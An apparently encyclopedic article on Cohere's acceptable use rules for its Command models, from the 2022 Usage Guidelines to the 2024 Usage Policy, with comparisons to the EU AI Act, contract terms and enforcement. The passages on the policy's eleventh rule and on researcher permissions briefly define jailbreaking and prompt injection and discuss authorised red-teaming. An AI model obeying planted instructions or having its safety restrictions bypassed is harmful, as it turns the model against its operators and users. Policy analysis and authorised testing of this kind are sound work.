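# Cohere's Usage Policy for Its API and Command Models: The Versions and What Changed

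## The first rules for API developers: Cohere's Usage Guidelines

Cohere is a Toronto-based company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to other businesses. Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded it in 2019. Many of its customers work in regulated fields such as finance, healthcare, energy and government. Cohere (2025) writes that these customers require high standards of safety and security from a supplier because of both sector regulations and their own compliance policies.

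Command is Cohere's family of text-generating models, which includes Command R, Command R+ and Command A. Businesses use them to summarise documents, work across languages and answer questions using their own files. Customers can use the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model that Cohere runs and receive the answers. Cohere also supplies its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and as private installations.

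An API usually puts a third party between Cohere and the person who reads the output. If an insurer builds a chatbot on Command, Cohere deals with the insurer and the insurer deals with the public, so Cohere needs rules about what the insurer may build. Such rules are called an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers. The developers make the rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence, and can then limit or close the account of a customer who breaks them.

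A model card, by contrast, describes a model, its test results, the uses its developer intended and the uses the developer advises against. Ignoring that advice is not normally a breach of contract. The model's own refusals come from training and filters, and they limit what it will write regardless of what the customer has promised. For example, a customer can get different output from a Cohere model under the same contract by switching its safety mode. Oracle's *Add Safety Modes to Cohere Models in OCI Generative AI* describes a "strict" mode, in which the model is meant to avoid violence, sex and profanity, and a "contextual" mode, in which it may produce some sexually explicit or violent material for creative or academic work.

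Cohere's *Terms of Use* of 7 September 2022 bound users to the model cards and a statement about the training data, as well as to the usage guidelines. Klyman found that developers do not generally refer to model cards in their terms, so Cohere was unusual, at least on paper. It is hard to see how a customer could breach a description of training data.

### The joint principles of June 2022

On 2 June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published joint recommendations for organisations that develop or deploy large language models. The first recommendations, in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), concern misuse. Providers should publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm, for instance through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). The guidelines should also name the domains in which a use needs extra scrutiny and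 ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should also build the means to enforce the guidelines.

The remaining recommendations concern unintentional harm and the people involved. Providers should evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, and add safety advice for particular models and uses. They should hire teams with diverse backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who label data and review outputs with respect. The three companies based all the recommendations on their experience selling access through APIs, and they expected them to change considerably as commercial uses developed.

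Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support. So did Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, who added that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result, and that more voices should take part. In an April 2024 blog post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman treats the 2022 statement as an early sign of a shared norm among developers. Klyman returns to Liang's point in a later paper, saying that developers write these policies without input from users and alone decide what counts as acceptable.

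### The disallowed uses

In its *Usage Guidelines*, Cohere asked developers to understand the models, document their applications, and avoid a list of disallowed uses. The list took up most of the page. Cohere described the entries as illustrative and reserved the right to end access over harms it had not listed.

The list was long by the standards of the time. Klyman identified 127 kinds of prohibited use across the 30 policies and counted 46 of them in Cohere's. OpenAI's policy also had 46 and Anthropic's had 69. The average for developers that do not release their models' weights was 20.

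Under the first heading, "Violence and threats", Cohere banned incitement to violence, the promotion of self-harm, sexual exploitation (including the sexualisation of minors) and hate speech. The entry on self-harm listed anorexia and bulimia alongside cutting and suicide. Only three other developers in Klyman's sample, Character.AI, Meta and Mistral, had a rule on eating disorders.

"Antisocial and antidemocratic uses" was the most unusual part. Besides harassment and distributing graphic sexual or violent material, it covered "insensitivity", which Cohere defined as belittling victims of serious physical or emotional harm, "even if unintentional". The ban on perpetuating racism or sexism included the same phrase. Read literally, the insensitivity rule would be broken if a developer's news summariser produced a flippant line about earthquake victims, even if the developer didn't intend it.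 *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which sorted company policies and government rules into 314 categories of risk, cited the clause on belittling victims to show how much companies' wording varies on a single subject. Mistral's terms, for comparison, prohibited denying well-documented events such as the Holocaust.

The rule applied regardless of intent, even though Cohere knew its models could produce harmful text. In Cohere's *Data Statement*, its safety team wrote that the company trained some models on unfiltered text so that they would reflect the world "including its current harms and biases". It trained its text-generating models on filtered data, but with the aim of "minimizing harmful generations", not eliminating them. Developers therefore carried the contractual risk of a flaw that originated in Cohere's models. Klyman objects to acceptable use policies in general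 because they shift responsibility to users who are often badly placed to bear it. The objection is weaker for Cohere's customers than for individual chatbot users, since a company can test and filter an application before release. It still has some force because testing can't rule out every harmful output.

The ban on sowing division did depend on intent. Cohere put the word "intentional" in the rule's name and defined the offence as sharing divisive generated content "in order to turn a community against itself". An argumentative newsletter would break the rule only if its publisher meant to set a community at odds. The neighbouring ban, on political manipulation, covered any attempt to influence political decisions or opinions, deceptive or not, so it applied even to an honest campaign leaflet. Nine of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample restricted political content. All nine were start-ups;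 Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

Cohere's guidelines had two rules on identity. The first, listed under antisocial uses, banned applications that attempt to characterise gender, race or ethnicity. The second banned classifying or profiling people by any protected characteristic, or inferring one from text written by or about them. This second rule is close to the example in the joint principles. Neither rule had an exception for purpose, so a researcher checking a hiring process for bias could have estimated applicants' gender from their letters only if Cohere interpreted the rules loosely.

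Under "Deceit", Cohere listed four kinds of conduct:

- fraud, including phishing and catfishing (luring someone with a false online persona);
- spam, including the manipulation of search engines;
- misrepresentation;
- misinformation, meaning harmful false claims about government policies or public figures, with applications "founded on unscientific premises" included.

The entry on misrepresentation barred developers from passing off "raw" output as human writing. If a person had supervised the output, Cohere objected only to false identities or to one person posing as many. An employee could apparently check a generated letter and sign it with their own name.

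Under security and privacy, Cohere named only spearphishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) and attacks on a model to extract personal information. It did not list malware, although the 2022 terms of use separately barred customers from sending viruses or malicious code through the service.

The rules on "unsafe unsupervised uses" were more distinctive. Cohere banned "posting content to social platforms in an automated way", with no exception for harmless content. A shop that let software write and publish a daily post about its opening hours would have broken the rule. AI21 Labs had a milder version that applied only when more than 100 people might see the post. Cohere also banned applications that did not disclose that their content was machine-generated.

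Cohere prohibited general-purpose social scoring by public authorities. It also prohibited feeding a model's output into a larger system that would influence "actions, decisions, or policies" with no human in the loop, meaning no person who reviews the result before it takes effect. This second ban applied however minor the decision was. It covered a loan refusal and, read literally, software that forwards customer emails to the right department. Cohere presumably didn't mean to prohibit email routing, but a customer's lawyer could rely only on the text. The ban would also have covered a filter that deletes abusive posts automatically, although Cohere's data statement recommended its unfiltered models for content moderation.

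The "Other" category covered two uses. The first was plagiarism, meaning tools that promote academic dishonesty. The second was "intentional manipulative redirection of attention", meaning sharing positive generated content to draw attention away from harmful actions. A company that flooded the web with generated stories about its charity work during a pollution scandal would fall under this rule even if the stories were true, because the rule concerned their purpose.

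### Understanding the models and documenting harms

Cohere made knowledge of its models part of the application that every developer had to submit for approval. On the guidelines page, it recommended a 2020 survey of pre-trained language models by Qiu and colleagues and said that such models may learn grammar, facts about the world (within the limits of the training data) and social biases such as common stereotypes from text. Developers also had to keep up with the models' limitations, which would change as the models improved.

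The guidelines were less strict about documentation. Cohere "encouraged" developers to consider and write down the potential harms of whatever they built, and asked them to give their users a link to the model card and an explanation of how the application used the model's output. In one example, a developer who trains a classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, should document for users how the classifier learned and how it behaves. The page did not require developers to send Cohere an assessment of harms or to publish one. The joint principles had called for model providers to document weaknesses, and Cohere gave its customers a less demanding version of the same task.

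### The Command R model card

Cohere gave more concrete advice for individual models. Its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, updated on 31 October 2024, describes the two models as tools for generating text and code, answering from retrieved documents and operating other software. Cohere tested them on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology, and reports that toxic answers were very rare. It also warns that toxic text is still possible, especially in long conversations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited Cohere for publishing these results but did not count them as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

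The card is stricter about decisions affecting people in some places than in others. Cohere first says that it does "not recommend" using the models on their own for decisions that significantly affect individuals, such as access to financial services, jobs or housing. That leaves room for a system in which a person makes the final decision. Further down, Cohere rules out any use of language models for decisions about individuals or the groups they belong to, and calls ranking CVs dangerous because of known biases.

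The card ends with three examples of misuse, each of which, according to Cohere, violates both the Usage Guidelines and the terms of use:

- **Astroturfing:** generating text that creates the illusion of public discussion or opinion, on social media or elsewhere.
- **Misinformation and other harmful content:** generating news or other articles that manipulate public opinion, or any content that aims to incite hate or mischaracterise a group.
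- **"Human-outside-the-loop":** generating text that could serve to make important decisions about people without human review.

The third example is narrower than the rule it illustrates. Cohere's guidelines covered any action, decision or policy, while the card refers to important decisions about people, which is probably closer to what Cohere originally meant.

### When the guidelines applied

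Cohere did not date the guidelines. The page is marked only "Updated about 1 month ago", which doesn't establish a date unless we know when someone read it. The terms of use of 7 September 2022 link to the guidelines and bind users to them, so the guidelines existed by then, three months after the joint principles. It is unclear whether they were already online in June 2022.

The best evidence for the wording comes from 2024. Klyman's table of policies, last updated on 18 April 2024, lists the "Usage Guidelines" as Cohere's policy for Command, and Klyman's analysis attributes the rules on eating disorders, political content and automated posting to Cohere. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* places the clause on belittling victims in the mid-2024 text. The Command R card still referred developers to the guidelines on 31 October 2024. Cohere replaced them with its *Usage Policy* on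 21 November.

Cohere seems to have revised the guidelines in between. *Going Live*, its undated page on moving an application into commercial use, requires developers to state whether their project involves any of the "sensitive use cases outlined in our usage guidelines", and Cohere's safety team can then approve it. The guidelines described above contain no such list. A revised version probably added a middle category, which would have matched the joint principles' call to specify domains that need extra scrutiny. Cohere may instead have used "sensitive" loosely for the disallowed uses, but it would make little sense to approve something the company has banned. No copy of such a revised version has come to light, so its date and the uses it listed are unknown. Cohere's undated changelog announcing new terms of use, a new privacy policy and a new customer agreement does not mention the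 guidelines.

In 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* still quoted the old guidelines' sentence permitting stress tests and adversarial attacks on the API to show what Cohere allows.

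## The Usage Policy of November 2024: eleven prohibitions and what changed

Cohere's *Usage Policy* of 21 November 2024 replaced rules for API developers with rules for everyone who uses any of the company's products. Its eleven prohibitions, which Cohere calls "universal requirements", apply to every user. A shorter set of additional duties applies to customers who build Cohere's models into their own product, which Cohere calls a Customer Application. An employee who drafts memos with Command has to follow only the prohibitions, while an insurer with a Command chatbot on its website also has the additional duties.

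Separate contracts make the policy binding. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), which covers the API, prohibits customers from using the service or developing an application in a way that violates the policy.

### The eleven prohibitions

Users may not engage in, facilitate or promote any of these activities:

1. **Child sexual exploitation:** anything that "exploits, abuses, or endangers children", and any sexually explicit content involving minors.
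2. **Incitement of violence or harm:** inciting violence, threats, extremism or terrorism; glorifying or facilitating self-harm; sexual exploitation; hate speech; and promoting hatred or discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability.
3. **Illegal activities:** breaking any applicable law, giving instructions for crimes, or "intentionally generating Outputs that may infringe" someone's intellectual property.
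4. **Weapons and controlled substances:** anything connected with making, selling, trafficking or marketing either.
5. **Compromising privacy or identity:** violating privacy rights, unlawfully tracking a person's location, "unlawful social scoring", and using biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) to identify people in real time or to infer their emotions or protected characteristics.
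6. **Compromising security:** breaking into computer systems, spam, phishing, and creating or processing viruses and other damaging code.
7. **Surveillance and predictive policing:** "illegal profiling or surveillance", including spyware, untargeted scraping of facial images and predicting who will commit a crime.
8. **Fraudulent or deceptive practices:** misleading or harmful deep fakes and fake reviews, academic dishonesty, subliminal or "purposefully deceptive" techniques likely to cause significant harm, and practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities.
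9. **Misinformation and political campaigning/lobbying:** "harmful misinformation and disinformation", attempts to manipulate public opinion, and disrupting democratic processes, for instance by discouraging voting.
10. **Abusing Cohere's services:** interfering with safety features or bypassing restrictions, including through jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its safety restrictions) and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read).
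11. **High Risk Activities:** uses that could reasonably be expected to cause death, harm to health or severe damage, and "automated determinations about individuals" in areas such as employment, housing and insurance.

Cohere limits some of these bans to unlawful conduct, but not others. Tracking someone's location breaks the fifth rule only if the tracking is unlawful, which depends on the country. The rule on viruses has no such limit, so an antivirus company that asks Command to explain a captured virus is "processing" one, even though its purpose is defensive. The company would need to rely on Cohere's exception for authorised research or on a lenient interpretation of the rule.

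The November 2024 policy drops the phrase "even if unintentional", which Cohere had attached to two of the old rules. Intent still isn't always necessary for a violation. Cohere asks users to report violations "including by any Outputs", which implies that a model's answer can break the policy by itself. A chatbot that produces hate speech unprompted could put its operator in breach.

### Extra duties for Customer Applications

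A customer must ensure that its application complies with the eleven prohibitions and that the application's users "understand and are required to comply with" substantially similar rules. The insurer can require visitors to comply by writing similar bans into its website terms, but it is less clear how it would ensure that visitors understand them, since few people read such terms.

If a public-facing application interacts with people, the customer must also tell them that they are dealing with an AI system. If it interacts with minors, the customer must also follow any specific child-safety regulations and add appropriate controls, such as age verification and content moderation. Cohere doesn't specify whether the rule on minors covers only products aimed at children or any chatbot that a child might open, so a company with an open website would be safer assuming the broader meaning.

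In the EU, a legal duty to disclose chatbot use now overlaps with the contractual one. According to the law firm Cooley, legislators kept this and other transparency obligations on schedule for 2 August 2026.

### What changed from the Usage Guidelines

| Status | Usage Guidelines | Usage Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Incitement to violence, promotion of self-harm, hate speech | The same bans, plus extremism and terrorism; no mention of eating disorders |
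| Kept | Sexual exploitation, including of minors | The same ban, with a separate category for children |
| Kept | Phishing and spam | The same bans, plus social engineering |
| Kept | Tools that promote academic dishonesty | Academic dishonesty |
| Narrowed | Profiling people by protected characteristics, or inferring these from text | Inferring protected characteristics from biometric data |
| Narrowed | Output that influences any decision with no human in the loop | Automated determinations about individuals in certain areas |
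| Narrowed | Any attempt to influence political opinions or decisions | Manipulating public opinion, political propaganda, disrupting democratic processes |
| Narrowed | Any application that does not disclose machine-generated content | Public-facing applications that interact with people |
| Narrowed | Distributing sexually explicit acts, torture or abuse | Sexual content involving minors; sexually exploitative or abusive uses |
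| Dropped | Insensitivity towards victims | None |
| Dropped | Automated posting to social platforms | None |
| Dropped | Harassment as a separate offence | None, though threats, privacy violations and illegal acts remain covered |
| Dropped | Sowing division; drawing attention away from harmful actions | None |
| Added | None | Weapons and controlled substances |
| Added | None | Predictive policing, facial-image scraping, emotion inference |
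| Added | None | Malware, jailbreaking and prompt injection |
| Added | None | Subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Added | None | Uses that could cause death, injury or severe damage |

"Added" here means new to this document, since Cohere's 2022 terms of use already barred malware.

Many of the dropped and narrowed rules had been hard to apply literally. A shop can now let software post its opening hours every day. A company can also route customer emails automatically, because routing an email does not normally determine a person's rights or access to services. A publisher of adult fiction no longer faces a general ban on distributing sexually explicit material.

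The change to the rule on protected characteristics matters more. Under the guidelines, a retailer could not use Command to guess customers' religion from their messages. The new clause concerns biometric data, so it doesn't cover typed messages. Depending on where it operates, the retailer might still violate privacy law, and therefore the policy. The change also helps researchers who infer applicants' gender to check hiring for bias.

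The table doesn't fully capture the change to social scoring. Cohere used to ban general-purpose scoring by public authorities, whether or not the law allowed it. It now bans "unlawful" scoring by anyone. The rule now covers private companies, but it appears to no longer cover a government that has legalised its own scoring system.

Cohere can still act against misuse that a removed rule used to cover, because it describes its prohibitions as illustrative. Its API agreement also bars customers from using the service in a way that harms Cohere's reputation. A news summariser that mocks earthquake victims could fall under that clause, even though Cohere has removed the insensitivity rule.

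### Comparison with Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Several additions closely resemble Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which bans a short list of AI practices. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, about ten weeks after the date on Cohere's policy. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch explains.

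Cohere does not mention the Act in the policy, so the evidence for a link is the wording. Both texts refer to "untargeted scraping of facial images" and to the risk of a person "committing a criminal offence". Cohere also gives "race or political opinions" as its examples of protected characteristics, and these are the first two items in the Act's list of traits that nobody may infer through biometric categorisation. Cohere's lawyers are unlikely to have arrived at all this independently, but the company hasn't confirmed the source of the wording.

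The scope of the two texts differs from practice to practice:

- **Social scoring.** *Article 5* covers scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Cohere's rule has roughly the same reach inside the EU because it covers "unlawful" scoring. It is narrower in countries with no comparable law.
- **Emotion inference.** The EU ban applies to workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Cohere's has neither limit. Software that detects anger in a customer's voice would break Cohere's rule but fall outside the EU ban, which protects employees and students.
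- **Facial scraping.** The EU ban concerns images from the internet or CCTV footage. Cohere doesn't limit the source, so its wording is slightly wider.
- **Predictive policing.** The EU ban applies when a prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Cohere's definition covers any assessment of the risk that a person will commit an offence. Read literally, it could include a bank's estimate that a customer will commit fraud, even if the bank relies on past transactions.
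- **Subliminal and deceptive techniques.** Both texts require a likelihood of significant harm. The EU ban also covers "manipulative" techniques and applies if distorting someone's behaviour is merely the effect. Cohere refers to techniques used "to distort behaviour", which suggests a purpose. On the other hand, Cohere doesn't require the distortion to be material, as the EU does.

Cohere lists both predictive policing and scraping as examples of "illegal profiling or surveillance", which complicates the comparison. Cohere probably bans the listed examples everywhere, since its definition of predictive policing doesn't mention the law. But a police force in a country that permits predictive policing could still argue that its work isn't illegal and so isn't covered.

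The rule on emotions is also ambiguous. If "based on biometric data" applied only to protected characteristics, the rule would ban inferring emotions from ordinary text, including with software that sorts product reviews into happy and unhappy ones. Cohere probably did not intend this, because its documentation menu still listed sentiment analysis in June 2026, according to a capture by ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

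EU legislators have since extended Article 5, adopting the amendment on 8 July 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes two new bans, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such foreseeable output, even if the developer designed them for something else. Cohere's policy already covers sexual material involving children. It has no separate rule on intimate images of adults, although its clauses on deep fakes, privacy and sexual exploitation would cover most cases.

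### How the High Risk clause applies to hiring software

Cohere prohibits its customers from engaging in any High Risk Activities. The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, for systems such as recruitment software that companies may sell if they meet extra requirements.

Suppose a retailer uses a tool built on Command to read job applicants' CVs and send rejection letters with no human review. This is an automated determination about individuals, and Cohere names employment as one of the areas its rule covers. The retailer would break the rule even if the tool's decisions were fair and accurate.

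Another tool ranks the 400 applicants for a recruiter, who chooses whom to interview. If the recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one factor, a person has made the decision, but if the recruiter opens only the top 20, the software has effectively rejected the other 380. The new policy has no test for telling these cases apart. It doesn't define "determination", and it no longer includes the phrase "without a human in the loop".

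Cohere's other documents give mixed guidance. Its terms for customers who use its models through third-party marketplaces make the customer responsible for "determining where human review is appropriate" (Cohere, 2026). That suggests the retailer can design its own process, at its own risk. But the Command R model card warns that ranking CVs is dangerous, and the API agreement requires customers to follow Cohere's documentation, which it defines very broadly. A retailer that ranks applicants with Command R could therefore breach its contract without violating the Usage Policy. However, the card is a weak basis for a general ban because it covers only two models and still refers to the guidelines that Cohere replaced.

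The last tool only summarises each CV. The policy seems to allow this, because Cohere exempts "backoffice uses" from the High Risk category and gives document summarisation as an example. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a summary that ends with "not recommended for interview", since that includes a judgement of the applicant. A retailer might also claim that automatic rejection is back-office work because applicants never interact with the software. That reading would exempt most of what the rule covers, and Cohere's examples (summaries, transcription and internal tools for finding information) all involve helping employees rather than making decisions about outsiders.

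The exemption also creates a problem outside hiring, because it applies to the whole High Risk category, including uses that could endanger health. A hospital might use Command to summarise patients' records, and a summary that omits an allergy could kill someone. The danger clause seems to prohibit this use, but the exemption seems to permit it. Since Cohere added the exemption "for the avoidance of doubt", the hospital has the better argument under the text, although that doesn't make the use safe.

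The API agreement also restricts all three hiring tools. It prohibits customers from submitting personal information other than the business contact details of their own authorised users, unless the parties sign a separate agreement. A CV consists largely of personal information, so a retailer on the standard terms can't send CVs to the API, even for summaries that the Usage Policy allows. The 2026 marketplace terms contain no equivalent ban, perhaps because Cohere does not normally receive the customer's data under that arrangement.

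### Honest campaigning and lawful pharmacies

Under the heading "Misinformation and Political Campaigning/Lobbying", Cohere prohibits harmful misinformation, manipulation of public opinion and interference with voting. This is narrower than the heading, which suggests a ban on all election campaigning, and the text below the heading never mentions lobbying. Cohere lists "political propaganda" as a form of harmful misinformation, so the term doesn't obviously include an accurate leaflet about a candidate's tax plans.

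Under the API agreement, section headings "have no substantive effect", which gives the narrower reading some support. Strictly, though, that clause covers the agreement's own headings, and the Usage Policy is a separate document. The change in wording is better evidence, because Cohere used to prohibit attempts to "influence" political opinions and now prohibits attempts to "manipulate" them. Honest campaigning is therefore probably allowed. A campaign manager would still be wise to get Cohere's agreement in writing, because an opponent may define manipulation broadly and the heading doesn't support the narrower reading.

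Cohere's ban on controlled substances may apply even to pharmacies that sell them legally. Controlled substances include ordinary medicines such as morphine, whose sale the law restricts but permits. The ban covers any activities related to their production, sale or marketing, and it doesn't contain the word "illegal". Cohere used "illegal" or "unlawful" in several neighbouring rules, so a lawyer could infer that it left the word out deliberately. A separate rule already prohibits illegal activities, so the substances clause would add little if it covered only illegal sales.

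On that reading, a licensed pharmacy could not run a chatbot that handles morphine prescriptions. The back-office exemption wouldn't help with internal work either, since it applies only to High Risk Activities. This is an odd result for a company that sells to healthcare and life-sciences businesses, and Cohere may well have had drug dealers in mind. But the wording is fairly plain, and the pharmacy would have to rely on a guess about what Cohere intended. A licensed gun shop or a manufacturer of military equipment would have the same problem.

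### Whether the policy is still current

No later version of the policy has come to light. Copies from Cohere's documentation site in July 2026 and its main website in September both carry the November 2024 date. Their wording is the same, except that one uses numbers where the other uses bullet points. Cohere has since updated its API agreement (dated April 2025) and its marketplace terms (dated 22 July 2026), and both refer customers to the same policy page.

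ConductAtlas has logged several changes to that page, but its machine-written records are unreliable. In May 2026, it reported that Cohere had removed the entire policy, but the text was there in June. The change it logged on 11 June involved menu items. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports one modified sentence on 10 September, but the accompanying excerpt showed only navigation links and model names. A later ConductAtlas page, last captured on 21 October, says the tracker has recorded no change since it began, which contradicts its own log.

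Cohere can update the policy by posting a new text on its website, so customers may get no advance warning. Under the marketplace terms, Cohere promises at least 30 days' notice before it amends the agreement, but the agreement incorporates the Usage Policy "as updated by Cohere from time to time".

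## How Cohere says it enforces its rules, and what applies to downloaded models

Cohere's first control was to approve uses before launch. Under the Usage Guidelines, every developer had to submit an application describing their planned use, even a shop that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries.

### Getting a production key

Cohere later replaced this with a declaration by the customer. Anyone who registers gets a free trial key, which limits how many requests they can send. To get a production key, which allows commercial volume, an organisation must accept Cohere's API agreement and terms, acknowledge the models' limitations, and state whether its project involves any "sensitive use cases". It can create the key at once if it declares none. Otherwise, Cohere may keep the key at trial limits until its safety team approves the use. Cohere promises a review within 72 business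 hours, which is three working days if each day counts as 24 hours and nine if each counts as eight.

The wait could delay a launch. In an older, undated version of the page, Cohere allowed trial users 10 chat requests a minute and 1,000 a month, compared with 10,000 a minute on a production key. The monthly limit works out to about 33 requests a day, enough to test a chatbot but not to run one on a busy website. Cohere also warned that it might revoke the key of anyone who launched without completing the process, which it said took less than three minutes.

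The system depends on honest answers, because Cohere doesn't describe any check on customers who answer no. A spammer who lies may get full access sooner than a hospital that tells the truth. Honest customers may also struggle to answer, because Cohere still refers them to its "usage guidelines" for the list of sensitive uses, and the November 2024 policy contains no such list. The closest category is High Risk Activities, which Cohere prohibits rather than reviews. A bank that wants Command to draft letters explaining loan refusals, after an employee has made each decision, would have to guess whether Cohere considers this sensitive.

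A June 2026 copy of Cohere's documentation index for the *v1 API* still summarises the Usage Policy with an instruction that developers "get approval for their use case". The policy has no such requirement, and the production-key page contradicts the instruction for ordinary uses. The summary also includes an instruction to document potential harms, so it is almost certainly left over from the guidelines.

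The API key process may matter less for Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026. Cohere (2026) offers free use up to a rate limit with either type of key and directs production use to Model Vault, its dedicated hosting service, so a production key alone apparently doesn't give a customer commercial-scale access to the model.

### Sanctions, reporting and research

The guidelines listed only one sanction, ending a developer's access. The Usage Policy lets Cohere "restrict, suspend, or terminate" access, so it could slow down a customer's requests while it investigates a complaint. Cohere can act if it learns of a violation or if someone is "otherwise misusing or abusing" its services. Since Cohere doesn't define misuse, it keeps much of the discretion it had before.

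Cohere used to ask for reports of apparent violations within 24 hours. It now asks anyone who becomes aware of one to report it to the company's safety address immediately. Users of its hosted platform can also press a thumbs-down button on an output. Cohere says it will report child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

The rules for researchers became stricter. Under the guidelines, a university team testing whether Command would write phishing emails could attack the model without asking first. The team then had to disclose any output that broke the rules, report it immediately and use it only to document the test responsibly. But Cohere also prohibited "vulnerability, penetration or similar testing" in its 2022 terms of use, so the team could not fully rely on this permission.

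Jailbreaking violates the Usage Policy unless Cohere has specifically authorised the research or the work fits its Responsible Disclosure Policy. Cohere's *Trust Center* describes the disclosure policy as rules of engagement for security research, such as finding vulnerabilities, and Cohere rewards security reports through a bug bounty programme. A test of harmful writing may not count as security research, so the university team should write to the safety address and wait for permission.

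Requiring permission helps Cohere tell a researcher from an attacker. It also lets the company decide who may test its models, and Cohere sets no deadline for answering requests and no criteria for refusing them. The API agreement also prohibits using the service for benchmarking. A team that compared how often Command and rival models refuse harmful requests could break that rule even with an exception to the Usage Policy, unless Cohere's permission also covered the agreement.

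### What the contracts add

Cohere has broader powers under its contracts than under the policy. The table compares its April 2025 API agreement, its licence for customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud as updated in July 2025 (Cohere, 2025), and its July 2026 licence for products sold through resale partners. All three require customers to follow the Usage Policy.

| | API agreement | Azure licence | Resale partner licence |
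|---|---|---|---|
| When Cohere can suspend access | At any time, for any reason | If the customer doesn't fix a suspected material breach within 14 days of notice; sooner if there is a risk of irreparable harm or a risk to other customers | When Cohere determines that the client has broken the use restrictions |
| Time to fix a material breach before termination | 15 days | 14 days, or none if the customer can't fix it | 14 days |
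| What Cohere can check | Use of the API and, on request, the customer's application | Usage data such as volume | Usage reports, and audits with 10 days' notice |

The 15 days in the API agreement offer little protection. In the meantime, Cohere can suspend the customer, who still owes fees, or revoke the customer's keys without consent. Either side can also end the agreement at any time through the website. Cohere defines its "discretion" as the right to decide "arbitrarily and without any implied obligation to act reasonably".

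An Azure customer is in a better position because it would normally receive written notice and have 14 days to fix a problem, such as a chatbot that starts producing fake reviews. Cohere kept this notice period in its July 2026 marketplace terms.

Under the API agreement, a customer that breaks the rules must also cover losses that Cohere suffers because of the breach. The customer also loses Cohere's copyright assurance, a promise to pay if someone successfully sues the customer because an output infringes their copyright. Read literally, these terms mean that an insurer that broke the spam rule could lose this protection in an unrelated dispute over a generated brochure.

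Cohere can only use these powers if it finds out about a violation, and it often can't see how its models are being used. Cohere writes that customers mostly run the models in their own environments, where it has no access to their inputs. On Azure, it doesn't normally see prompts or answers either. In the usage data, a jump in volume from a spam campaign might look the same as one from a busy sales season. Cohere therefore has to rely heavily on audits, outside complaints and customers reporting themselves. The API agreement and the Azure licence require customers to notify Cohere immediately if one of their users breaks the agreement.

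### Limits on training competing models

All three contracts mention competing models, though the Usage Policy doesn't. API customers may not use the service or its outputs to build or train a "similar or competitive product or service", and Cohere gives a competing AI model as an example. They also may not use the service for the benefit of a direct competitor, which includes any company that sells or licenses large language models.

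A retailer might collect 50,000 answers from Command and use them to train a smaller language model for its own help desk. The retailer doesn't sell AI, so its model hardly competes with Cohere's, but the model could still count as "similar". The retailer has a weaker case under the partner licence, because Cohere lists "generating training data for large language models" as an example of what clients may not do.

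The marketplace terms are stricter in that they also bar customers from using Cohere's products to understand how to build a competing model. But Cohere clarifies that using Command to power a chatbot is not in itself competition. Customers might otherwise worry that any chatbot was a "similar" product.

### How Safety Modes relate to the policy

Cohere announced its strict and contextual modes in *Introducing Safety Modes* (August 2024). According to Cohere's *Safety Modes* page, the chosen mode determines a safety instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives. In one example, a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the plague. The model refuses in strict mode and answers in contextual mode, the default.

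Customers can turn the modes off on some older models, but not on Command R7B (released in late 2024) or anything newer. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on in every mode.

Changing the safety mode doesn't change what the customer has agreed to. Turning the modes off on Command R is presumably not the kind of bypassing that the policy prohibits, because Cohere provides that option, but it doesn't give the customer permission to generate hate speech. Strict mode doesn't guarantee compliance either. A tool that automatically rejects job applicants breaks the High Risk rule even if its rejection letters contain nothing offensive.

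Strict mode is also unavailable for many business uses. If a customer gives the model documents or tools to work with, Cohere applies contextual mode whatever the customer selects. An insurer whose chatbot answers from its policy documents, for example, would have to add its own filters if it wanted tighter limits.

### No published cases and no formal appeal

Cohere's policy, contracts and guidance on production keys set out what it may do to enforce its rules, but they include no enforcement cases or figures. They don't show how many accounts it has suspended, how often it rejects a sensitive use, or whether it has ever ended a contract over the Usage Policy.

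They also contain no formal appeal route. The closest provision is a complaints clause in the 2022 terms of use, where Cohere promises to "do our best" if a user believes the company has broken the terms. A user who finds the answer incomplete can write again, but Cohere sets no deadline and offers no independent reviewer.

An API customer could sue in Toronto but would struggle to show that a suspension was wrongful, because the agreement allows suspension for any reason. The agreement also rules out compensation for lost profits, which would probably be the main loss for a business whose chatbot went offline.

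### The licence for older Command weights

Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, also releases open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It released the Command R weights for non-commercial use. A user asked for a more permissive licence in *License*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Cohere's representative replied that the company wanted researchers and developers to experiment with the weights, but not commercially.

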